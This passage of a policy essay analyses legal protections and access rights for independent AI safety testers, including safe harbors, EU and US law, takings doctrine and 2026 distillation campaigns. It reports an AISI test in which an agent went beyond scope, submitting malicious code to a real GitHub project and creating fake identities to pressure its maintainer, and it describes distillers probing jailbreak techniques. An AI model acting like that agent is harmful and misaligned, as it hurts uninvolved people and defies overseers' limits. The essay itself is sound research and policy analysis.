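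Developers would object most to paragraph 5, since commercial copiers could also claim to be researchers. If 1% of the accounts Anthropic banned in the second half of 2025 had made that claim, the company would have had to answer about 14,500 claims. The requirement to notify the provider should reduce that number, because a false notice would leave a written record and give the provider a reason to examine the account more closely. A legislature could also let providers suspend accounts immediately for suspected fraud if they gave their reasons afterwards.

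The wording also can't help a team if the developer refuses to give it an account in the first place, or stop the developer from withdrawing a model from all its customers, because either would require a duty to provide access.

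## Deciding who may rely on an exemption and on what conditions

A research exemption should protect anyone who tests a model responsibly, whoever employs them. Lawmakers can write this kind of conduct test, or a status test that protects only certain institutions or approved people. Developers can check status more easily, but a status test could exclude Southen, an artist without a university post, and most of Carlini's team. A status test makes more sense when someone has to give researchers secret weights or personal data. Under either test, the exemption should protect researchers from claims by the model's owner, but not from claims by outsiders whom the research harms.

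### Tests based on status

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets "research organisations" mine text and data for scientific research. These are universities, research institutes and other bodies whose main goal is research, or teaching that includes research. They must be nonprofit, reinvest all their profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognizes. A company with decisive influence over the organization must not get preferential access to its results. This rule stops a company from setting up a nonprofit to get its findings first, but a company can still fund a university laboratory and influence which questions it studies.

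The American exemption for mining films and electronic books is narrower. It covers researchers affiliated with a nonprofit college or university, and the students and technical staff who work under their direction. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, would not qualify on its own because it is not a university.

Under the Digital Services Act, which gives researchers access to data from very large online platforms, a regulator approves "vetted researchers" for a particular project. Article 40(8) requires them to show that they:

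- belong to a research organization, as the copyright directive defines it
- are independent from commercial interests
- have disclosed who funds the research
- can keep the data secure and protect personal information
- need the data they request, and request no more than is proportionate
- will study systemic risks in the EU or measures against them
- will publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time

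A 2025 delegated act sets out the procedure and gives the regulator up to 80 working days, almost four months, to decide. A developer could change a hosted model in that time, so Project A might get permission to test a version that no longer exists. Advance approval also suits a request for a fixed set of data better than red teaming, where each prompt may depend on the model's previous answer.

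The Act is less strict about data that platforms already make public. Researchers at nonprofits outside academia can access it without belonging to a research organization. An AI law could similarly allow black-box queries without approval but require vetting for anyone who wants the weights of a closed model.

A government could also limit the exemption to its own institutes and to evaluators it accredits. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, would qualify. But official status doesn't guarantee that developers will cooperate. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that with Mythos 5.1 the company for the first time released a model without sending it to AISI.

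Developers already apply their own status tests when choosing researchers for their access programs. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helps applicants get in. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, OpenAI also decides which tests its network of outside red teamers carries out, and some members work as little as five to ten hours a year. If a legislature used these programs to define who qualified, developers would decide who could rely on the exemption.

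### Tests based on conduct

In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Amateurs and professors can qualify on the same terms. Their only purpose must be to test, investigate or fix a security flaw, and they must design the work to avoid harming individuals or the public. They must also use what they learn mainly to make the class of product they tested, or its users, safer.

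The policy does not protect someone who finds a flaw and uses it to extort the owner, even if they call this research. Prosecutors must consult a specialist office before bringing any charge under the Act, and must inform the deputy attorney general if they want to proceed against its advice. Consultation should make charging decisions more consistent, but the policy protects researchers only from federal prosecution. Ahn and Contarino (2022) warn in *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* that researchers may still face civil liability.

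The policy also fits AI research imperfectly because it refers to security flaws. HackerOne's *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024) asked the department for a policy to protect AI red teaming and trustworthiness testing. That October, Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming* reported that officials were updating their advice to companies on how to receive reports of flaws, and would ask researchers about their fears of prosecution. But in January 2026 HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the 2022 policy still did not necessarily cover all AI research.

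HackerOne published its own successor that month, the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. It covers tests for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which would include bias and dangerous advice. The promise not to sue holds even if the researcher bypasses technical protections. The company also waives conflicting terms of service "on a limited basis", but it does not expressly promise to keep the researcher's account open.

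The new wording is narrower than the Justice Department's 2022 policy in one respect. It requires the findings to mainly benefit the tested system or its users, whereas the policy refers to the whole class of products. Project C might fail this test because it could teach researchers a lot about how traits pass between models without making the tested model any safer. The wording also leaves out people who never use a system but suffer from its flaws, such as a job applicant whom an employer's model rejects. A statute should protect research that benefits the public or improves general knowledge of AI safety.

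A lot also depends on who judges good faith. Meta and Anthropic, as mentioned earlier, reserved that decision for themselves. IBM (2025) requires researchers to design their work to avoid harming IBM as well as the public, a condition that a company could read as excluding embarrassing results. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance is fairer because it advises companies not to decide alone, to refer to accepted best practice when they disagree with a researcher, and never to withdraw protection retroactively. Under a statute, a court would make the final decision.

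The table compares the tests. The entries on gaming are possible tactics, not reported cases.

| Test | Whom it shuts out | Who decides | Wait before starting | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU research organization | Most companies, journalists and unaffiliated researchers | A court, if the owner sues | None | A company steers a university laboratory that it funds |
| US university exemption | The same people, and nonprofit institutes that are not universities | A court, if the owner sues | None | A company recruits a professor as nominal leader |
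| EU vetted researcher | Anyone without a research organization, or with commercial ties | A national regulator | Up to 80 working days | An applicant hides a sponsor |
| Government or accredited evaluator | Everyone the government has not approved | A government agency | Depends on the scheme | Developers hire the most lenient evaluator |
| Justice Department policy | People with any purpose besides security | Prosecutors | None | An intruder calls a break-in research |
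| HackerOne's AI safe harbor | People who do not report to the company | The company and the researcher | None, once the company adopts it | A copier reports a minor flaw as cover |

Developers reasonably object to exemptions that depend on a user's conduct. When thousands of suspicious queries arrive, a company can check whether the sender's university is on a list, but it can't see what the sender intends. A court may settle the question years later, and by then a commercial copier may have finished copying the model.

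A law could reduce this problem by making status helpful but not required. Longpre and colleagues propose that developers let trusted universities or nonprofits authorize accounts for safety research. The law could presume that researchers with that approval acted in good faith, and the developer would have to rebut that presumption. Other researchers would have to prove their good faith with a research plan, query logs and a record of what they did with the outputs. The universities and nonprofits would have to approve people they don't employ, or the presumption would help only academics.

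### Six hard cases

A journalist fails the status tests unless she works with a qualifying institution. She may also fail the conduct tests, because her main purpose is to inform readers, not to improve the model. A statute could solve this by making accurate reporting on a model's risks a protected purpose. The *New York Times* is a harder case because it tested OpenAI's models to support its own lawsuit. If a legislature wants to protect testing for litigation, the statute should say so explicitly.

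Independent researchers benefit most from a conduct test. Southen could show that he studied whether Midjourney produced near-copies, kept a record and reported what he found. But he opened new accounts after the company banned him. He should keep his protection if the company banned him because of the research, the same distinction proposed earlier for deciding whether access is lawful.

A rival laboratory's safety team often has the necessary skills, but also a commercial reason to misuse the results. HackerOne addresses this in its statement by objecting to work that duplicates a system "to create a competing product or service", whoever does it. Carlini's colleagues at Google DeepMind could qualify for an exemption under that rule. The law could require such a team to record who has seen the outputs and to keep them from colleagues who train commercial models.

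An auditor should not lose protection just for being paid. HackerOne's statement says that conduct may not be in good faith if, for example, someone withholds findings until they are paid, but charging a fee for the work is different. The fee should not depend on the results. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a similar condition in Anthropic's draft bill, which would let developers pay the evaluators who assess them. An auditor hired by the developer already has permission and rarely needs an exemption. An auditor hired by a competitor or investor does need one, and should disclose who is paying.

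A researcher abroad can satisfy some status tests, since neither Article 40(8) nor the definition it borrows requires a research organization to be in the EU. The Justice Department's policy would protect a team in Toronto from federal charges in the United States but not from Canadian law. An American exemption should therefore apply regardless of the researcher's nationality and location. It should also state that exempt research is not an extraction attack under H.R. 8283. Otherwise, the Toronto team could be safe from a lawsuit and still be placed on the attackers list.

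An AI agent has no legal rights, so the law has to apply to the person who runs it. Excluding agents from the exemption would rule out studies like *AuditBench*. But the Justice Department's test, as quoted in Alston & Bird's *DOJ Issues New Policy on CFAA Prosecutions*, depends on both the defendant's conduct and intent, and an agent can do things that nobody intended. The exemption should require researchers to limit the systems an agent can reach, log its actions and be able to stop it.

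### Reporting, publication and personal data

The exemption should require researchers to report serious flaws to the developer, but not to announce every test beforehand. A developer who knows about a test could adjust the model or treat the researcher's account differently. Researchers who do give notice would benefit from the protection against account closure proposed in the last section.

AI researchers have no settled rules on when to publish. Longpre and colleagues found wide disagreement about whether to warn companies first and whether to release the prompts that caused a failure. Some researchers share their findings only with close contacts, so others can't check them. In its disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, Anthropic says it supports public disclosure and only wants to coordinate the timing. But it also tells researchers not to reveal a flaw to anyone else without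 notice from the company, so a researcher could wait indefinitely if the company never responds.

A fixed deadline would prevent that. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in widely used products, normally gives companies 90 days to fix a problem before it publishes the details. The same limit could apply to a working jailbreak or extraction method. A general result, such as the share of Project A's answers that were dangerous, helps attackers much less, and researchers could publish it as soon as they had told the developer. The deadline has to apply even if the flaw remains, because a complete fix for jailbreaks may be impossible. Details that would help someone build a biological weapon are an exception, and researchers should give those only to the developer and a responsible agency.

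Researchers also have to protect personal data that appears in a model's outputs. If Project A's team finds that a model reveals private addresses, the team needs enough examples to prove the leak but has no reason to collect thousands. Deleting all the evidence would prevent replication, so the team could publish a redacted set and let other researchers check the originals under supervision. AISI and Anthropic used a similar arrangement when they investigated the incident described below. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few people at each organization could analyze the full transcripts, while a larger group could see redacted ones.

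These duties should not all be conditions of the exemption. If a team that reported a flaw two days late lost all its protection, developers would have a reason to search for small mistakes. A legislature could impose a modest penalty for late reporting or careless storage and remove the exemption only for serious breaches, such as extortion or reckless disregard for people's safety.

### Harm to people outside the test

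In July 2026 AISI set AI agents a hacking challenge in a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, agents targeted real people or organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that the incident caused harm.

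AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as was common in such tests, so the agents did not break out of a closed system. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable within the intended scope. AISI had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran, and it admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable.

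AISI (2026) published a further account in October, together with the investigation by Järviniemi and colleagues. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, then let the model continue in a simulation. After about four edits, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside the test's scope. But it still attacked in every run they observed, even after 16 edits. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A tester would normally put such an instruction in the prompt, where it might work better, but a condition that only required researchers to tell an agent not to cause harm would be too weak.

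AISI would pass almost any status test, and it needed no exemption because it had Anthropic's cooperation. Yet Anthropic could not consent on behalf of the maintainer, who had never agreed to take part. A research exemption replaces permission that the owner refuses to give, so it should not authorize more than the owner could. HackerOne's statement has the same limit, since a company that adopts it cannot authorize tests on anyone else's systems.

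The rule against contractual override needs this limit too, and should void only terms that restrict research on the model itself. GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's actions broke its terms of service. A law that voided every term obstructing AI research might prevent GitHub from enforcing its terms, even though GitHub did not develop the model AISI was testing.

American law already gives outsiders some remedies, since the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) discuss similar incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests reached other companies' systems, and argue that running a capable model with its safeguards off and a connection to outside networks could be reckless under the Act. But the provision they cite requires intentional access without authorization, and a researcher could reply that she never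 meant the agent to enter anyone's system. No court has decided how to judge intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

Preserving these claims gives researchers a reason to contain their agents, but it could also deter small teams that can't afford a lawsuit. The exemption can leave the ordinary law in place rather than make researchers liable for every accident. Under that law, a written risk assessment may help a researcher show that she was not reckless, as Cohen and colleagues advise companies. Outsiders can also agree to a safe harbor by promising not to sue. GitHub, for example, promises researchers in its bounty program that it will not pass details of their reports to an affected third party unless that party commits not to sue.

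A short clause would be enough: "This exemption does not limit any claim by a person other than the owner or provider of the tested model." For claims about the research itself, the law should count a provider's affiliates and hosting companies as part of the provider. Otherwise, a cloud company could sue Project A over the same queries that the developer had to tolerate. The clause would add little risk for the four projects as described, because Projects A and D send queries to a model and collect its answers, and Projects B and C can do most of their work on their own computers. The risk is much greater for a team that gives an agent hacking tools and an open internet connection.

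## Choosing between protection from liability and a duty to give access

Most independent testing is done on models that researchers can already access, so it needs only protection from liability, as long as that protection also stops developers from closing researchers' accounts. An access duty helps researchers who lack the access they need, such as Project B's team, who couldn't get a closed model's weights through protection from liability alone.

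The table separates protection from lawsuits and protection from suspension, because a researcher can lose an account without ever being sued.

| Project | Protection from lawsuits | Protection from suspension | Access duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Removes the legal threat | Meets its main need | Needed if the developer refuses an account or retires the model |
| B, open model | Needed if a new right restricts copying | Not needed | Not needed |
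| B, closed model | No help without the weights | No help | The only legal instrument that helps |
| C | Needed if the terms forbid its training | Keeps the supply of outputs open | Needed if it must fine-tune a closed model that the developer won't let customers fine-tune |
| D | Needed if its method counts as extraction | Keeps the interface available | Needed if the developer removes the feature under study |

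### The safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues' March 2024 proposal is still the most complete plan for protecting AI testers. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting it, according to Stanford HAI. The plan asks developers to make two voluntary commitments, called a legal safe harbor and a technical safe harbor.

Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to threaten or sue anyone over good-faith research. In particular, it would:

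- make no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for getting around technical protections
- treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act
- waive any terms of service that forbid the research, for that purpose only
- make it known that the research was in good faith if someone else sues

The promise would cover tests for security flaws and for any behavior that the usage policy prohibits. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days) and avoid harming users. The company could not be the only judge of good faith. A researcher might have to justify her conduct in court afterwards, so someone who used research as a cover for misuse would not be protected.

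A company's promise can't bind a prosecutor, however. In some places it is a crime to make an image generator produce certain material, even as a test. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to publish clear guidelines and, where appropriate, create safe harbors from criminal law.

Under the technical safe harbor, a company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, even if the research was against its interests. It would also restore accounts it had wrongly restricted. It is difficult to tell researchers from people who only claim to be researchers, and the suggested solution is to have outsiders help decide.

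Universities, nonprofits or government bodies could approve researchers in advance. Each organization would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. The authors propose a trial through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US program that shares computing and other resources with researchers. The University of Michigan has already acted as an intermediary for research on data about Meta's users. But the authors concede that this approach would be severely limited if companies accepted only a few partners or left out their critics.

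The alternative is a review after a suspension, which the authors combine with registration beforehand. A team would register its members, affiliation, access key, timetable and the prohibited subjects it planned to raise. If the company's monitoring flagged the account, staff would look for a registration. Without one, they could suspend the account. With one, they would check three things:

1. whether the account belongs to a recognized research institution
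2. whether the violations match the registered plan
3. whether the researcher has broken the rules on disclosing flaws

Even if the account passed every check, a company with concerns could suspend it and explain why to the researcher's organization. The researcher could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get a decision in about 30 days.

This would suit Project A fairly well, since its 20,000 alarming queries would match a plan written before the first one was sent. But the check on institutions would exclude Southen, and the company could suspend an account before the dispute was resolved. A statute could require the company to keep the account open during the appeal unless it had evidence of fraud or imminent harm. The statute could also let an independent body hold the registered plan until the company flagged the account, so that the company would not know about the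 test in advance.

### What developers offer voluntarily

In February 2025, Stanford HAI reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Companies have since adopted parts of the proposal. HackerOne's AI safe harbor contains most of the legal promises but not the technical ones. HackerOne offers it to its customers, who include Anthropic, but each customer decides whether to adopt it (HackerOne, 2026).

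Other programs fund research without protecting the researchers. In 2025 Anthropic offered free credits for work on AI safety and alignment, but only for already public models. In a separate program for scientists, Anthropic says that participants are not exempt from its usage policy and that it will act when an organization's prompts reach its violation thresholds. If the same rule applied to safety researchers, Project A's team could receive free queries and lose its account for using them as planned.

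OpenAI's public safety program rewards some findings that its ordinary terms would make risky to pursue. It accepts reports of ways to evade bans or limits on automation, and of outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, which Project D might find. Reports of text that hijacks a user's AI agent qualify only if the attack works at least half the time. That threshold makes reports easier to check, but a dangerous answer that appears once in 1,000 attempts, as Project A might find, can still matter when millions of people use a model.

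A few evaluators work much more closely with developers. Anthropic lists the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and METR among the organizations that have tested its models. But this access is voluntary, as the release of Mythos 5.1 showed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports a wider trend. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that the largest developers had weakened important safety commitments as their models became more powerful. Researchers can use voluntary programs while they last, but they can't plan a multi-year study around them.

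### Researchers' rights under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act places a legal duty to give outside researchers access on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

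Under Article 40(12), researchers can ask a company directly for data that is publicly accessible on its service. For nonpublic data, Article 40(4) requires vetting. The European Commission's *FAQs* (2025) describe the procedure, which has been in force since October 2025:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal to the regulator in her own country or in the country where the company is established.
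2. The regulator where the company is established makes the decision.
3. If it approves, it sends the company a reasoned request that specifies the data and how the researcher will use it. She may receive a copy or have to work in a secure system from which no data leaves.
4. The company can ask for changes and must give reasons. Commercial concerns may justify tighter security but do not automatically justify a refusal.
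5. The company can also propose mediation, but the regulator isn't bound by it and still makes the final decision.

The main advantage of this procedure over a voluntary program is that the company does not choose the researchers. But it has practical problems. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research center, points out that researchers have to request specific data without knowing what companies collect. Companies should publish catalogs of their data, but these need not be complete. Much of the work also falls on the Irish regulator, because most of the large platforms are based in Ireland.

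Enforcement can also be slow. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, two years after opening its investigation. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, explains that X's terms barred researchers from scraping public information and that its formal access procedure created further obstacles. About €40 million of the fine was for restricting researchers, according to Brussels Signal's *Musk’s X to challenge €120 million DSA fine in top European court* (2026). The rest concerned X's paid checkmarks and advertising archive.

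X has appealed, arguing in part that the Commission read Article 40(12) too broadly (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-120/26*, 2026). The Commission accepted corrective measures from X in July 2026 (Satellifacts, *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X*, 2026), but the lawsuit continued. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X in court (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). A ruling for X could narrow researchers' rights before anyone has tested them against an AI developer.

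If the decision stands, it could greatly affect Project A. OpenAI's terms outside Europe ban automatic extraction, and the Commission could object if OpenAI enforced a similar ban in Europe against researchers who qualified under Article 40(12). Unlike posts on X, though, a model's answers don't exist until someone asks for them, and OpenAI could argue that an answer shown to one user isn't publicly accessible data.

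It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) conclude that it covers the search function, but that the status of ordinary chat is uncertain. They think chat might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. They also mention that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Article 40 suits this kind of research into the effects of a product in use. A vetted team could perhaps request OpenAI's records of dangerous answers, but "data" would have to be interpreted very broadly for Project B to get a model's weights or activations.

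### Model access under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act deals with models more directly, but it gives the right of access to the Commission. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

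To evaluate a model, the Commission can require access through an API "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording seems broad enough to let appointed experts do Project B's work on the developer's computers, although it doesn't mention weights. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers already apply, although developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

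An independent team has no right to start this process. If Project A found a serious danger, the team could send its results to the scientific panel, which might warn the Commission, which might then order an evaluation. The team could not insist on any of these steps, and it could take part in the evaluation only if the Commission appointed it.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, goes further in some ways. Signatories to its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks before release. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one, or if an early search finds no suitable evaluators. After release, they must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with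 the fewest safeguards.

Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for their tests or for publishing the results. The evaluators must protect user data, avoid disrupting the service and follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. This comes close to combining the safe harbor of Longpre and colleagues with an access duty. But the developer selects the evaluators under its own published criteria, and it may provide access only through an API, which might not give Project B's team access to activations. Signing is also voluntary. In 2025, Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

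### American audits and resident evaluators

No US federal law requires developers to give researchers access to their models. The government has a voluntary safety review, but little about it is public. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review apparently excludes openly released models, and that companies may feel unable to refuse it because the government could respond with export controls. The exclusion wouldn't stop Project B, but it leaves more of the testing of open models to independent researchers.

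Under SB 315, Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety procedures by reading documents and interviewing staff, and may never test the model or look for failures that the procedures overlooked.

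The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could see a model during development, while the developer can still change its training. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed something similar in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), along with mandatory risk assessments and outside testing. His proposal makes it harder for other developers to argue that such access is unworkable, but it doesn't show that they would accept evaluators they had not chosen.

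### Access for governments, auditors and independent researchers

These laws and proposals serve different people, all of whom can be called "independent." A government evaluator is independent of the company but not of the government. A hired auditor may form independent judgments but works within a contract. Researchers who choose their own questions, as Project A's team does, have the most freedom but usually the least access.

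| Group | Who sets the questions | EU position in late 2026 | US position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government evaluators | A public agency | Power to demand model access | Voluntary review; resident evaluators only proposed |
| Hired auditors and evaluators | The developer or a legal standard | Outside evaluations under the voluntary code | Annual audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Independent researchers | The researchers | Platform data; no general right to models | No general right |

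A legislature could combine liability protection with a duty to give access, depending on what each group lacks. Everyone who meets the conduct test should be protected from lawsuits and suspension, because this doesn't require the developer to reveal anything that customers can't already reach. Government evaluators should be able to inspect closed models before and after release. Independent teams could apply to a regulator for deeper access to a particular model, as vetted researchers do for platform data. The regulator would decide who qualified, and the developer could propose safer methods but not veto the project.

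Project B's researchers could ask to run their own analysis on the developer's servers. A list of approved experiments would be too restrictive, because researchers often discover what to measure only after seeing the first results. The Digital Services Act has a useful rule for this. According to the European Commission, companies should not restrict the analytical tools that vetted researchers use.

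### Cost, security and capture

Developers can object that access duties cost money and staff time. At one cent a query, Project A would cost only $200, but Project B might need specialized hardware and engineers to help set up its tools. A law could apply only to the largest developers, limit the number of projects like B each year and require researchers to pay for computing at published rates. Public grants would have to cover that charge for teams that couldn't afford it, or only rich institutions would benefit.

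Security is a poor argument against protecting Project A, which uses the same interface as any customer. It is a better argument against broad white-box access, and it supports keeping the weights in secure facilities and limiting what researchers can take out. Developers already accept some risk of leaks when they work with outside evaluators, but it is less clear whether a regulator can choose people as carefully as a company would. The government could reduce the risk by checking applicants' backgrounds and making them liable for deliberate leaks.

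The opposite worry is that developers will give access only to friendly evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) judged external reviews at frontier companies to be "far from independent", with narrow coverage of risks. An evaluator who depends on a developer for future access has a reason to avoid embarrassing questions. A regulator could assign evaluators from a pool and pay them from a levy on all large developers, so that no company could reward or punish individual evaluators.

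But a regulator can also favor an industry, or lose interest when a new government takes office. This is a strong reason to keep liability protection separate from any approval system. If an agency rejected Project B, the team would lose the chance to inspect a closed model, but it should still be able to study an open one or query the closed one without the agency's consent.

### When access could amount to a taking

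In the United States, developers could also argue that a duty to give access amounts to a taking of their trade secrets. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to register pesticides. Whether the agency's use or disclosure of that data was a taking depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted it. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. After Congress changed the rules in 1978, Monsanto knew that the agency could use and disclose the data, so it had no claim over data it still chose to submit in exchange for registration.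 Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could only seek compensation, and the Court would not block the program.

An access duty for future models looks fairly safe under *Monsanto*, especially if it is a condition of permission to release a model. A duty would be more vulnerable to legal challenge if it applied suddenly to existing models, or if it exposed secrets that developers had already given the government under a promise of confidentiality.

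Developers have a better precedent in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients, which the state could publish. A federal appeals court struck down the requirement as an unconstitutional taking. The lead opinion reasoned that publication would destroy the value of the secret recipes, and that permission to sell cigarettes in the state was not a benefit that justified such a condition. An AI developer could likewise argue that selling access to a model is ordinary business and not a privilege the government grants.

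The Supreme Court gave that argument some support in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), when it rejected the idea that raisin growers had to give up part of their crop in return for permission to sell the rest. But the Court distinguished *Monsanto* on the ground that raisins, unlike pesticides, are not dangerous. A legislature that documented the risks of frontier models would have good reason to compare them with pesticides.

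Inspecting a secret is also importantly different from publishing it. Massachusetts could have published the recipes for every competitor to read. An evaluator who works on the developer's servers under a duty of confidentiality doesn't disclose the secret, and a report that 2% of a model's answers were dangerous doesn't reveal its weights. Project D is a harder case because its findings could include a secret parameter. The team could publish how much leaked and how to prevent it but withhold the parameter, as Carlini's team did with the width of GPT-3.5.

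Whether a duty to give access is a taking may also depend on who carries out the inspection. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by giving union organizers a right to enter farms. It added that government health and safety inspections generally would not be takings. Government evaluators stationed at a laboratory fit that exception better than academics with a legal right to enter. Giving independent researchers access remotely or at a government-run facility would avoid the entry problem, but developers could still make some trade secret claims.

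A drafter could reduce the remaining risk by applying the duty only to models released after a stated date, requiring confidentiality for weights and training methods, and letting developers claim compensation if an evaluator's disclosure destroyed a secret. Protection from liability needs fewer of these precautions because it doesn't oblige the developer to hand over anything secret. A company forced to keep serving a researcher's account might still bring a property claim, but it would be selling her the same service it sells to the public, at the same price.

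## Keeping distillation and weight theft out of an exemption

An exemption can keep out commercial copiers by restricting what people do with a model's outputs. Query limits work badly because copiers spread their queries over thousands of accounts, which honest researchers usually don't do. The exemption should require researchers to study secret weights where the developer keeps them, since nobody can recall a leaked copy.

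### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, attributed over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The three companies used proxy services that resell access to American models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' queries with those of unrelated customers.

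Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued the White House's April memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* quotes his accusation that distillation campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaking to expose proprietary information. According to The Signal's *US warns of 'industrial-scale' efforts by China to extract AI technology* (2026), the resulting models don't fully match the originals but cost much less to develop.

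In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model by distilling one of Anthropic's models. Ruwitch (2026), in *Allegations of AI distillation spark debate about IP theft*, notes that Moonshot reportedly denied this and that Anthropic itself had not made the accusation. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation and named Claude Fable 5 as the source.

That month, Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* described campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. The largest, by Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July. The counts for five of the laboratories add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February total.

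Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, which comes from Anthropic and the US government. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a Chinese technology expert who thinks the accusations are meant to hold China back. But Tian once headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

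### Attackers who posed as researchers

According to Anthropic, people who set up fraudulent accounts most often exploited educational accounts, security research programs and startup programs. The company has tightened its checks on all three. This is the closest published evidence that distillers pose as researchers, but Anthropic does not say how many accounts came through each program or describe any distiller who claimed to be studying safety. Distillers also hid their identities by using stolen payment cards and a reseller that MiniMax ran through a shell company.

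A distiller's queries can also look like research even if nobody lies about their purpose. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find which would get past Claude's protections. Project A would look much the same in the developer's records. The difference is that the laboratory then used the successful techniques to collect training data on a larger scale.

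### How much distillation helps

The three American agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, but Toner thought it unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up. A proper experiment would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without distilled data. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, explains that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

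Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models do relatively well at science and programming, perhaps because those skills are easy to distill or because the companies invest more in them. CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market would not run these campaigns if they didn't benefit from them. That is good evidence that distillation helps, but it is cheap enough that even a modest gain could justify it.

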